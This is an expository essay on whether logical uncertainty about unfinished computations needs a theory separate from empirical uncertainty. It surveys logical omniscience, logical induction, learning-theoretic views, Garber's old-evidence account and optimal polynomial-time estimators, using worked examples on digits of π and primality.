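# Whether logical uncertainty needs a theory separate from empirical uncertainty

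## Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about computations

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person can read an entire computer program and not know what it will print, and a mathematician can accept every axiom of arithmetic without knowing whether a given conjecture is true. Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about what the world is like, such as whether it rained in Lisbon last night or which card is on top of the deck. Probability theory has a well-developed account of empirical uncertainty. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists disagree about whether logical uncertainty needs its own theory or is ordinary learning by a reasoner with limited time to compute.

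Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, explained the difference with two programs. The first is inside a black box. You can feed it inputs and read its outputs, but you can't look inside to see which program it is. Even unlimited powers of deduction wouldn't tell you, because you lack information about the box. The second program is printed on a sheet of paper. It searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about prime numbers, among all proofs shorter than a googol (10^100) symbols, and prints whether it found one. The program may be short, and you may understand every line. You still don't know what it prints, because you haven't done the necessary computation, even though you need no more measurements of the outside world.

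A reasoner has empirical uncertainty when it hasn't made enough observations to know which of several possible states the world is in. It has logical uncertainty when it hasn't done enough computation to know what follows from what it already knows. A bounded reasoner, one with limited computing time and memory, has both.

One way to tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart is to ask whether thinking alone would help. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, imagine a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm you know. You might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, or because the machine works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and you haven't done the calculation. Thinking can't reveal how the coin landed, but with the digit, "reasoning alone in a dark room can change your beliefs",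 as the group wrote in a shorter version of the paper.

Most real questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. A poker player doesn't know the opponent's cards and hasn't worked out every hand those cards could make. An engineer who asks whether a bridge will survive a storm has no measurement of the wind and hasn't finished solving the equations for the steel. Soares and Benja Fallenstein write in the abstract accompanying MIRI's *New report* (2015), "Most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty". In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe an extreme case in which an agent knows the exact mathematical description of her universe, and so has nothing left to observe, but is still unsure of most of what that description implies, including nearly everything that will happen.

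### Why standard probability leaves no room for it

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1; someone who thinks a hidden die is as likely to show a six as any other face has a credence of 1/6 in "six". The sample space is the set of possibilities among which the reasoner divides that belief, in this case the six faces. Conditioning is the rule for taking in evidence. On learning E, the reasoner replaces P(A) with

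P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

If a friend peeks at the die and reports an even number, the credence in "six" rises from 1/6 to (1/6) / (1/2), which is 1/3.

Trouble starts with a rule that looks harmless. If A implies B, then every possibility in which A holds is also one in which B holds, so B must have at least as much probability as A:

P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B.

Suppose a reasoner is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and let T be any theorem. Because the axioms imply T, we have 1 = P(axioms) ≤ P(T) ≤ 1, so P(T) = 1. This holds whether or not anyone has found a proof of T. Logicians call this logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical consequence of what one is certain of.

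The rule applies to the 10^100th digit of π, which nobody has computed. A finite calculation would settle whether the digit is even, so the axioms imply either "even" or "odd". The rule requires a credence of 1 in whichever answer they imply and 0 in the other. A credence of one half, which most people would think sensible, therefore violates the laws of probability. Those laws also don't help anyone find out which answer is correct.

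Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this ideal reasoner with Alexei, a video-game player who can hold a whole game in his head. Alexei may be uncertain which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given sequence of button presses would do in a given game.

Logical omniscience also makes proofs uninformative. Conditioning on a statement T that already has probability 1 changes nothing, since P(A and T) / P(T) is then just P(A). When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. An ideal Bayesian, who follows the laws of probability exactly and learns by conditioning, could not have changed its credence in response, because it would have given Zhang's theorem probability 1 before he proved it.

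The statistician I. J. Good saw the difficulty by 1950. One fix is to require P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 worked on relaxations of this kind. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this fix does not specify what the credences should be before the proof is found, which is when the reasoner needs them.

### Learning, and what its guarantees assume

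The other half of the dispute uses terms from learning theory, which an example can introduce. A drawer holds ten loaded dice. Nine are "low" dice, which land on 1 with probability 1/2 and on each other face with probability 1/10. The other is a "high" die, which lands on 6 with probability 1/2 and on each other face with probability 1/10. You take a die without looking.

Your prior is your credence before any evidence, here 0.9 that the die is low and 0.1 that it is high. Your hypothesis class is the set of models of the data that you can consider, here just "low" and "high". You learn by conditioning on each roll. After one six, your credence in "high" is (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.36. After two sixes in a row, it is about 0.74.

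Regret is how much less you earn because you had to learn which policy was best. Suppose you earn a dollar for each roll you guess correctly, and the die is in fact high. The best policy is to say "six" every time, which earns 50 dollars on average over 100 rolls. If you start by guessing "one", switch after a few sixes and average 48 dollars, your regret is 2 dollars. A regret bound guarantees that regret stays below some limit. Theorists usually want the limit to grow more slowly than the number of rolls, so that regret per roll shrinks towards zero.

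Realizability is the assumption that the true source of the data is in the hypothesis class. It holds for the drawer as described, but fails if someone has slipped in a die that favours threes. Threes then give you no evidence, since both of your hypotheses assign them the same probability, while ones and sixes turn up equally often and shift your credence in opposite directions. You swing forever between near certainty of "low" and near certainty of "high". Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the problems that can arise without realizability, along with badly calibrated probabilities and poor estimates of averages.

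Your overall probability for any sequence of rolls is still at least 0.1 times the probability that "high" gives it, because "high" makes up a tenth of your prior. Your total prediction error, measured on a logarithmic scale, therefore never exceeds that of "high" by more than log 10, however long the sequence is and whatever produced it. The same holds for any hypothesis you include, with one over its prior probability in place of 10. But this guarantee only limits how much worse your predictions can be than those of your hypotheses, and it doesn't ensure that you choose good actions.

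For a bounded reasoner, cases like the prankster's die are normal, because such a reasoner can only use hypotheses simple enough to compute with, and the world may be too complex for any of them to be true. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning agents, explained that infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped develop, is meant for learners that cannot assume realizability, the condition that one of their hypotheses is true.

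Logical uncertainty also arises in cases like the dice example when the hypotheses are harder to work out. To update on a six, you need to know what probability each hypothesis gave it, which is obvious for dice. But if a hypothesis is a simulation of the atmosphere that takes a month to run, you don't yet know what probability it gave to this morning's rain, so you can't tell how much the rain should change your confidence in it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the puzzle about mathematics is also a puzzle about ordinary empirical reasoning.

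### Three things "a separate theory" could mean

People who say that logical uncertainty needs a separate theory may be making any of three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject another.

The claim may be about norms, the standards that make a belief rational. A common defence of the standard norms is the Dutch book argument, which says that anyone who violates them will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. Ellery Eells noticed that this standard is too demanding, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) repeat the point in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. A bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the customer doesn't. For example, a bookmaker who has worked out that a certain digit of π is odd can charge 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is even. Either everyone with an unfinished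 calculation is irrational, or bounded reasoners need a weaker standard. One candidate, from the 2016 paper, is that a reasoner who has not run a program on the input 7 should still see that it can't output both 0 and 1, and should keep the credences for those two outputs from adding up to more than 1. On the learning view, an ordinary requirement of low regret might already be enough.

The claim may instead be about the space of possibilities. In Soares's printed program, "proof found" and "no proof found" both look possible, but one of them is mathematically impossible and the reader doesn't know which. If a sample space contains only consistent worlds, the program has the same output in all of them. To represent the reader's doubt, a theory has to admit counterpossible worlds, which assign outputs to programs in ways that may be mathematically false but that a bounded reasoner has not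 ruled out. It is still unclear whether these worlds are a new kind of mathematical object or just another list of unknown quantities, like the faces of a hidden die.

The remaining claim is about methods of learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* defines its field as the study of how an agent should use observations of her environment to reach correct and informative conclusions. If running a program and reading its output counts as an observation, the statistics of past runs may be all a reasoner needs to form beliefs about programs it hasn't run. If it doesn't count, or if the useful programs are too slow to run, the reasoner may need methods built on proof and logical structure.

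The answers can differ, since someone could hold that we need counterpossible worlds but that a reasoner should learn about them using only standard methods. Each of the seven problems below therefore needs separate verdicts on norms, possibilities and methods.

### The two views

Both camps start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs (a program of n bits gets weight 2^-n), updates on what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI has to be much bigger than the world it reasons about, so a theory of AIXI is of little use for understanding reasoners who live inside their world. Kosoy lists computational limits first among AIXI's problems. Nobody in this dispute thinks a real reasoner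 can be logically omniscient.

On the separate-theory view, logical uncertainty needs principles or mathematical objects that the theory of empirical uncertainty does not supply. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in 2016 that "probability theory lacks the tools to manage uncertainty about logical facts". Their 2017 paper makes the slightly more careful claim that reasoners cannot have such uncertainty if their beliefs respect basic logical constraints. This leaves room to relax the constraints and keep the probabilities. Their proposal, logical induction, assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences much as a market sets share prices, and they call it a partial solution.

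Demski and Garrabrant write that logic and probability, though each is a successful theory, "don't work together as well as one might think". They compare probability to a pair of scales, with possible worlds as the weights. An observation removes some of the weights and shifts the balance. They compare logic to a tree that grows from its axioms forever. A real reasoner has only seen part of the tree, so it doesn't know where all the weights should go.

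Kosoy holds the learning view, on which logical uncertainty is a case of ordinary learning under limited computation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023) proposes to "use a learning algorithm to form subjective beliefs about computations", through agents that can run programs and observe their outputs. She describes this framework as closely related to MIRI's notion of logical uncertainty. In it, beliefs about programs can depend on beliefs about the outside world, and vice versa. This learning differs from the textbook Bayesian kind because no algorithm can produce the complete truth about which programs give which outputs. Kosoy therefore treats the problem as nonrealizable from the start, and her agents must learn with hypotheses that leave out part of that truth.

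## A distant digit of pi and a coin in a closed box

Suppose someone tosses a coin and shuts it in a box before you can look, then asks you whether the googolth (10^100th) digit of π is odd. Most people would give both "heads" and "odd" a credence of one half. In *What's the Deal with Logical Uncertainty?*, a pseudonymous post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Ape in the coat (2024) argued that both answers are sensible for the same reason, and that logical uncertainty doesn't need a separate theory.

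The questions about the digit and the coin each have one fixed answer, but you lack the computing power to find the first and a way to see through the box to find the second. People who think the two cases differ fundamentally often point out that an unlimited computer would settle only the digit, but a device for seeing through boxes would likewise settle only the coin. Asking whether thinking in a dark room would help is a good way to find out which resource you need, but it doesn't establish whether the rules for credences should differ.

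If you repeated the toss with the same flick of the thumb and the same air currents, you would expect the coin to land the same way. This weakens the objection that the coin, unlike the digit, could have turned out differently. The credence of one half comes from grouping this toss with other tosses you know equally little about, half of which land heads. You can also group the googolth digit of π with other digits you know equally little about, and about half of the digits computed so far are odd.

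Philosophers were making a similar complaint decades earlier. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber found it absurd that, under standard probability, ignorance of logic is irrational but ignorance of the world is just bad luck. In his example, not knowing the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

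### What a false statement implies

One well-known argument against giving "odd" a credence of one half relies on the principle of explosion, the rule of classical logic that a contradiction implies every statement. If the digit is in fact even, then "the digit is odd" contradicts the axioms of arithmetic, so together with those axioms it implies that you will win a billion dollars. If you give "odd" a credence of 0.5, you must apparently give winning the billion at least 0.5 too, and so be willing to pay $500 million for a bet on a digit.

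To see where this goes wrong, call the refutable claim Q and let R be any other statement. Because the axioms refute Q, they also prove "either Q is false or R is true", which is all that "Q implies R" means here. A reasoner who is certain of every theorem therefore gives no credence to the case in which Q is true and R is false. Whatever credence she gives Q must all lie in cases where R is true as well:

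P(R) ≥ P(Q and R) = P(Q) = 0.5.

R could be anything, so it could be "Horse 1 wins the race", "Horse 2 wins" or "Horse 3 wins". Only one horse can win, so the three credences can add up to at most 1, but they add up to at least 1.5.

Nobody can consistently combine a credence of 0.5 in a refutable claim Q with certainty about every theorem, because "Q is false" is itself a theorem, and a reasoner certain of it gives Q a credence of 0. Someone who is unsure of the digit isn't certain of every theorem. She is certain that the digit isn't both odd and even, so she accepts that "odd and even" implies the billion. She isn't certain that "odd" implies it on its own, because she would first have to rule out "odd" by doing the calculation. The argument is appealing partly because it uses Q to mean both "odd" and "whichever parity is wrong". Her credence in "whichever parity is wrong" should be 0,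 but her credence in "odd" can still be 0.5.

Ape in the coat applied the same argument to the coin, to suggest that if it discredits a probability of one half for the digit, it also discredits one half for heads. The two cases differ because, if the coin landed tails, "heads" is false but no axiom of logic or arithmetic refutes it. "Heads implies that I win a billion dollars" is therefore not a theorem, and even a logically omniscient reasoner can give "heads" a probability of 0.5 and winning the billion a probability near zero. So textbook probability does separate the two questions, since an ideal reasoner can be unsure of the coin but not of the digit. This separation applies to ideal reasoners, however, and the dispute is over what a bounded reasoner should do.

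### Worlds with a different digit

Those who see a real difference mostly reply that the problem arises when you update. Conditioning on an ordinary fact means discarding the consistent worlds in which it is false. Everything you have seen fits both a consistent world where the coin lies heads up and one where it lies tails up, but the digit of π is the same in every consistent world.

Suppose you want your credence that P = NP, given that the trillionth digit of π is odd. (P = NP is the unproved claim that whenever a computer can check a solution to a problem quickly, a computer can also find one quickly.) If the digit is actually even, no consistent world has it odd, so the formula for conditioning divides zero by zero and the credence is undefined.

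One reply is that nobody constructs the coin's worlds either. A world that matches all your observations but has the coin the other way up would need a different flick, a different history behind that flick, and laws of physics that allow both. No one has written down such a world or checked it for contradictions. People just write {heads, tails} and assign a half to each. On this view, there is no reason to require more before writing {odd, even}. Defenders of the difference answer that we often build worlds with other physics, for instance in video games or by describing a universe that consists of a single bit flipping back and forth. But reasoning about the coin requires worlds that you might be living in now, for all you can tell, and those examples don't meet that requirement.

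The rejoinder seems right for a single question, and it partly answers the problem involving two mathematical claims, A and E. There are four combinations: both true, only A true, only E true, and neither true. Three of these are mathematically impossible, but you don't know which three. If you spread your credence over all four, P(A | E) is defined as long as E has nonzero probability. The combinations are very small counterpossible worlds, and they don't require new mathematics.

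The harder part is choosing the four numbers. You know enough about causes to treat a coin and tomorrow's weather as unrelated. You might also treat P = NP and a digit of π as unrelated, so that learning the digit doesn't change your credence in P = NP. Almost everyone thinks Zhang's theorem bears on the twin prime conjecture, but there is no agreed way to say how much. So the critics overstate their case when they call such credences undefined, but they are right that the laws of probability don't determine what the credences should be.

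Sometimes mathematics itself supplies the number. Cryptographers need very large primes, and they look for them with a randomised test. They pick a smaller number at random and use it to run a quick check on the candidate. A prime always passes. If the candidate is odd and composite (a product of smaller numbers), at least three quarters of the smaller numbers would expose it, so it passes with probability at most 1/4. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.5 that a candidate is prime, and sees it pass five times with fresh random choices, should end with a credence of at least

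0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1/4)^5) ≈ 0.999.

If the candidate is prime, there is no consistent world in which it is composite. The calculation still uses the probability that it would pass the test if it were composite. That probability makes sense because the theorem behind the test covers all odd composite numbers, so nobody has to imagine how arithmetic would differ if this particular number were composite. This is a good example for the learning view, but it depends on having such a theorem, and no one knows of a similar test for the parity of the googolth digit of π.

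### Applying the axioms only to what you know

If the laws of probability are too demanding for a bounded reasoner, a natural repair is to apply them only to the logical facts she has worked out. Ian Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), considered a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To obey the standard theory in full, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

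Hacking's remedy was to change what counts as possible. Under the Dutch book argument, credences are irrational if they lead to a loss in every possible state of the world, where "possible" normally means free of logical contradiction. Hacking replaced this with personal possibility, under which a state is possible for you if you haven't yet ruled it out by looking, calculating or any other means. A bookmaker who knows a digit's parity can still take money from a customer who doesn't, but the customer loses in only some of the states that are possible for her, so the loss no longer shows that she is irrational.

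It helps to watch the requirements tighten as someone learns. A student has a complicated formula for a huge number N and credences in three claims:

- A: N leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4.
- B: N leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4.
- C: N is odd.

Before she thinks about how the claims are connected, she hasn't ruled out any of the eight combinations of true and false, so any three credences are acceptable, even 0.9 for A and 0.2 for C. Then she realises that N is odd exactly when A or B holds. That rules out four combinations, and her credence in C must now be at least as high as her credence in A and her credence in B, and no higher than their sum. Credences of 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C satisfy this. They correspond to giving 0.1 to "A and B", 0.2 to "A only", 0.3 to "B only" and 0.4 to "neither".

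Then she realizes that a number can't leave two different remainders, so "A and B" is impossible. She removes that combination and divides the credences of the others by 0.9, so that they add up to 1 again. Her credences become 2/9 for A, 3/9 for B and 5/9 for C, and the credence in C is now the sum of the other two, as textbook probability requires. Someone who sees a die land on an even number follows the same procedure, removing the odd numbers and rescaling the rest, although they rule out possibilities by looking and the student does so by reasoning.

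Such a rule doesn't require everyone to be certain of any particular theorem, because for any theorem there may be somebody who hasn't worked it out. It still limits what a particular person can believe, which answers the worry that it forbids nothing. Once the student has seen how A and C are connected, she is mistaken by her own standards if her credence in C is lower than her credence in A.

A more practical worry is that the rule rewards laziness, since someone who never thinks acquires no logical obligations. Hacking's answer uses a theorem that I. J. Good also published in 1967. Good proved that free information never lowers the value you expect from your next decision, provided you will update properly. Suppose you win a dollar for correctly naming the parity of some digit of π. You expect 50 cents if you guess and a dollar if you calculate the digit first. You should therefore calculate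 whenever it costs you less than 50 cents, and someone who refuses a one-cent calculation is open to criticism.

The same reasoning explains why logical omniscience seemed to be a requirement of rationality. A being who could calculate instantly and without effort would have no excuse for not knowing every digit of π, though she might still need some effort to open a box. On this account, the coin and the digit differ in how much effort it takes to find the answer, and the same norms for belief apply to both. That favours the learning view on norms, at least for questions like these.

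### How an old fact can support a new theory

Garber wanted this kind of repair because of a puzzle about ordinary science. In 1915 Albert Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesians seem unable to explain how this could support the theory. If Einstein was already certain of the peculiarity, conditioning on it could not change his credence in the theory, so old evidence could never support a new theory. Richard Jeffrey, himself a Bayesian, thought this was the really troubling one of Glymour's objections.

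Garber answers that Einstein already knew about the orbit, and learned in 1915 that his theory implied it. A logically omniscient scientist would have seen the implication as soon as she wrote the theory down, so it could not have changed her mind later. The puzzle therefore comes from assuming omniscience, so a full account of learning from observation also needs an account of learning logical facts.

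Garber gives up the idea of a single ideal language in which a scientific robot could express everything. He thinks of probability as a pocket calculator, into which a scientist enters only the statements that matter to her problem. One of these can be "the theory implies the orbit". The calculator treats this statement, like "the coin landed heads", as a unit with no internal structure. Only the scientist considers what it means, when she sets her starting credences and when she checks a proof. Because the calculator has no information about which implications hold, she can give this one a credence strictly between 0 and 1 without breaking any law of probability.

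Garber adds one condition so that the word "implies" keeps some of its meaning. If h is the theory and e the evidence, the condition is

P(h and e and "h implies e") = P(h and "h implies e").

The condition requires a reasoner to give no credence to the possibility that the theory is true and implies the evidence, but the evidence is false. He proves that a reasoner can meet this condition and still be unsure of almost every implication.

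In a numerical example, Garber's reasoner is already certain of the evidence, so four cases remain:

| | Theory implies the evidence | Theory does not imply it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory true | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Theory false | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

She starts with a credence of 0.4 in the theory. Then she finds a proof that the theory implies the evidence, which eliminates the column for "does not imply it". The remaining cells hold 0.3 and 0.1, so her new credence in the theory is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. The theory has gained support even though her credence in the evidence was 1 throughout.

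Garber compared this with an approach he found in Good's work, in which a reasoner's credences change as she discovers more logic. On learning that h implies e, she sets her credence in e given h to 1 and then adjusts her other credences until they are all consistent again. This doesn't determine whether her credence in the theory should rise, fall or stay the same. In Einstein's case it has no effect, because the credence in the orbit given the theory was already 1. Conditioning on the implication avoids both problems, and the reasoner uses the same rule for proofs as for observations.

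This account fits Einstein only if he was unsure of the implication when he formulated the theory, and finding it was what raised his confidence. Garber expected the historical record to support him but did not examine it, and he reports that Glymour thought the facts about Einstein did fit. Glymour's objection was that the credences added little. He agreed that scientists discover a logical connection between theory and evidence, but thought the interesting task was to say what kind of connection matters. Garber replied that a contrived enough auxiliary assumption can connect almost any evidence to almost any hypothesis, so you need something like credences to say why some connections count for more than others.

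### Starting credences and unfinished thoughts

In Garber's example, the proof's effect on the theory depends on how the reasoner filled in the four cells. If the totals stay at 0.4 for the theory and 0.4 for the implication, but the two are independent, the top row becomes 0.16 and 0.24, the bottom row becomes 0.24 and 0.36, and the proof leaves her credence in the theory at 0.4. If the top row is 0.05 and 0.35 and the bottom row is 0.35 and 0.25, the same proof lowers it to 0.125. With those totals, she can fill in the cells so that the proof leads to any credence from 0 to 1 without breaking any rule.

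According to Garber, the theory gains if and only if the reasoner thinks the implication is more likely to hold if the theory is true than if it is false. In his table those credences are 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75, and 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. But he could find no illuminating description of when she ought to think so. For a hypothesis in biology and Kepler's laws of planetary motion, he saw no general reason to expect it.

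Each hypothesis about the loaded dice came with a probability for every face, but general relativity doesn't come with a probability that it implies the orbit of Mercury. The reasoner has to get that number from somewhere else, perhaps from her experience with similar calculations. Garrabrant and colleagues complained of essentially this gap. It would be unfair to count it wholly against the learning view, because Bayesians also disagree about starting credences for empirical questions, although their hypotheses there do assign probabilities to the data.

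Logical evidence also raises a problem of timing, because you can't stop gathering it while you work out how to respond to it. With empirical evidence, you can stop looking, think about what you have seen, and then look again. But suppose you add up the digits of a long number to find out whether it is divisible by 3, and you get 27. You learn that it is, and also that it is divisible by 9, which may matter to another credence you were in the middle of revising. Your calculations keep ruling out possibilities while you are still working out how to respond to the ones you have already ruled out. And if somebody else chooses which proofs you see and in what order, they may be able to steer which credences you end up with.

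Hacking's appeal to the effort of thinking has the same problem. To decide whether a calculation is worth doing, you have to estimate what you would gain from it, and that estimate is another calculation that takes effort. The estimate is trivial for a one-dollar bet on a digit, but for a mathematician deciding whether to spend a year on a conjecture, it may be nearly as hard as the original problem.

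The phrase "what the reasoner knows" is also vague. Someone may have proved a result years ago and fail to recall it when it matters, or know two facts and never put them together. The calculator model doesn't help much here, because its user must still recognise every statement that is true in all combinations of the entries. With 100 entries there are 2^100 combinations, far more than anyone could check one at a time. Wolfgang Schwarz observes that standard Bayesianism assumes all of an agent's information is instantly accessible. He would like a model that drops this assumption without guessing how the agent's mind stores information, but he isn't sure one exists, because the relevant facts may be too low-level to follow any simple pattern.

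These gaps do little to undermine a credence of one half in "odd". The two parities look alike, so one half is an obvious starting point, and no calculation that anyone can carry out would change it. The coin and the digit are therefore an easy case for the learning view. The gaps matter more for questions that a little computation can partly answer, because the reasoner then has to decide how much weight to give an unfinished calculation.

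## Estimating the answers to many hard computations

A few seconds of arithmetic can partly answer whether a large number is prime, but not whether the googolth digit of π is even. By the prime number theorem, about one in ln N of the whole numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln(10^100) is about 230, your credence that a randomly picked whole number near 10^100 is prime should start at about 1/230.

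Suppose the number turns out to be odd. Your credence should double, to about 1/115, because half of all numbers are even and no even number of that size is prime. Then you add up the digits and find that 3 doesn't divide the number, and you see that it doesn't end in 5. Only 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 of all numbers, or 4/15, pass these checks, and every prime of that size is among them. So your credence is now

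(1/230) × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4 = 3.75/230 ≈ 1/61.

If you tried every prime below 100 and none of them divided the number, your probability that it is prime would be about 1/28. If you had time to try every possible factor, that probability would become 0 or 1.

The calculation combines a deduction, that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide your number, with two frequencies. Of the numbers in a large class, 1/230 are prime and 4/15 pass your checks. These frequencies apply to your number because somebody drew it at random and you have no quick way to tell it apart from the others that pass. The sample space is the set of numbers that might have come up, so you don't need counterpossible worlds to calculate the probability.

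Kosoy (2016) applies the same arithmetic to a bet in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*. You see the number 7614829 on a car's licence plate, and a friend who is only guessing offers you 10 to 1 that it is composite. About 6% of numbers that size are prime, and multiplying by 3.75 gives roughly 24% (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%). The bet is worth taking if your credence that the number is prime is above 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who hadn't looked at the digits should therefore refuse, but noticing only that the number is odd doubles the estimate to about 12%, which is enough to accept. The number is in fact composite (271 × 28,099), so you would lose the bet.

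### Scoring a rule instead of an answer

It isn't obvious in what sense 24% was a better credence than 1%, since the number was composite, so 1% was closer to the truth and 0 would have been best. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, concludes that it makes no sense to assess credences for a single mathematical question, because the best output is always the truth, which a program could print without doing any reasoning. He therefore assesses plausibility functions, his term for rules that assign a number from 0 to 1 to every question in some class.

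To compare rules, MacFie uses a scoring rule, which penalises a credence according to how far it was from the truth. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the difference between your credence and the answer, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. If a share y of some group of questions has the answer "yes" and you give all of them a credence of x, your average score is

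y(1 − x)² + (1 − y)x² = (x − y)² + y(1 − y).

This is lowest when x equals y. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper, and you gain nothing under them by reporting a credence you don't hold.

If licence plates carried random numbers of about the size of 7614829, five possible rules would score as follows:

| Credence that the number is prime | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.063 |
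| Always 0.063 | 0.059 |
| 0 if 2, 3 or 5 divides it, otherwise 0.5 | 0.067 |
| 0 if 2, 3 or 5 divides it, otherwise 0.237 | 0.048 |
| The correct answer every time | 0 |

Checking for small factors helps only if you then choose a sensible credence. Someone who checks and then assigns a credence of 0.5 scores worse than someone who never looks at the number.

The last rule would always score best if computation were unlimited, so MacFie sets a limit and looks for the rule that scores best within it. The average score also depends on how often each question comes up, and MacFie assumes these frequencies are fixed. If an opponent instead chose the questions to hurt your score, your safest rule would be to answer one half every time, unless you could solve the problem exactly.

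Betting against an opponent is risky even if the opponent has limited computing power. Suppose you sell tickets that pay a dollar if a given logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. MacFie cites a theorem of Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma which implies that, unless P = NP, for any efficient rule you use to set prices, some buyer with an efficient rule can make more than some fixed profit from you at infinitely many problem sizes.

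MacFie describes Bayesianism as a kind of proof. Its premise is uncertainty about the physical world, and it uses arguments about rational bets to conclude that credences should obey the laws of probability. One way to extend the proof to mathematics is to satisfy its premise by inventing states of information in which mathematical facts differ. Logicians who do this usually take complete formal theories as their possible worlds. MacFie instead imitates the proof. He starts from limited reasoning ability, looks for rationality arguments that suit it, and accepts whatever rules follow, even if they aren't the laws of probability.

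For physical uncertainty, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against you exactly when some other set of credences would score better than yours however the world turned out. In mathematics, full confidence in the true answers would always score better, so this standard is too strict for a bounded reasoner. MacFie instead judges a rule for assigning credences by whether its average score is low (lower is better) compared with other rules the reasoner has the resources to compute. This norm is new, but it uses a standard that weather forecasters already apply to their predictions of rain.

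### Estimators that behave like conditional probabilities

Kosoy gives this idea an exact definition. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, which is the usual mathematical stand-in for "efficient". Take a class of yes-or-no questions with a probability distribution over the questions of each size k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". An efficient algorithm P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every efficient algorithm Q,

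E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

Here E is the average over the random choice of question, and ε(k) is an allowance that shrinks as the questions get larger. In one strict version, ε(k) must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on.

A simpler case shows the connection with conditional probability. Suppose someone draws x but tells you only a summary of it, such as which of 2, 3 and 5 divide it. Of all the rules that use only the summary, the one with the lowest average squared error returns the conditional probability of "yes" given the summary. Kosoy's definition replaces "uses only the summary" with "runs in polynomial time". An efficient algorithm receives the whole question but has time to extract only some of its information.

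The licence plate is no longer a hard case under this definition. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena announced a polynomial-time test for primality in 2002, so an optimal polynomial-time estimator for primality gives the right answer. The factor of 3.75 applies to a reasoner who can do much less computation, such as a person doing mental arithmetic.

Kosoy's example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can reverse except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but modern cryptography assumes that they do. Take a one-way function g that never gives two inputs the same output. Someone chooses two random strings of bits, x and y, and shows you g(x) and y. You have to say whether the number of places where x and y both have a 1 is odd. For x = 1011 and y = 1101 there are two such places, so the answer is no. Because g(x) determines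 x, you have enough information to work out the answer, and your uncertainty comes entirely from a lack of computing time. Kosoy shows that assigning probability one half every time is optimal, using a known theorem that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than a coin toss on this problem.

Kosoy doesn't have to impose the familiar laws of probability on a bounded reasoner, because a reasoner who aims only for low error ends up close to them. Optimal estimators are well calibrated, so if one returns values between 70% and 80% on a large enough share of the questions, then close to 70% to 80% of those questions have the answer "yes". If two properties exclude each other, adding their estimates gives a good estimate for "one or the other". Dividing the estimate for "A and B" by the estimate for B gives a good estimate for A among the questions where B holds, provided B isn't too rare.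 If A and B are independent in a suitable sense, multiplying their estimates gives a good estimate for "A and B". These results need technical conditions, and they hold only on average and up to small errors.

The theory even gives some meaning to counterpossible questions. Suppose it is hard to tell whether x has property B, and you want the probability that x has property A if it has B. Kosoy proves that, under certain conditions, any two optimal estimators nearly agree on this probability on average, including for values of x that don't have B. An estimator gives the probability that fits the questions it can't distinguish from this one, without describing a world in which mathematics is different.

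Optimal estimators don't always exist for algorithms that work without help. Kosoy proves that they exist for every problem if the algorithm receives advice, a short hint that depends only on the size of the question. But the hint can be the best short program for questions of that size, and finding it may take a lot of computation or be impossible.

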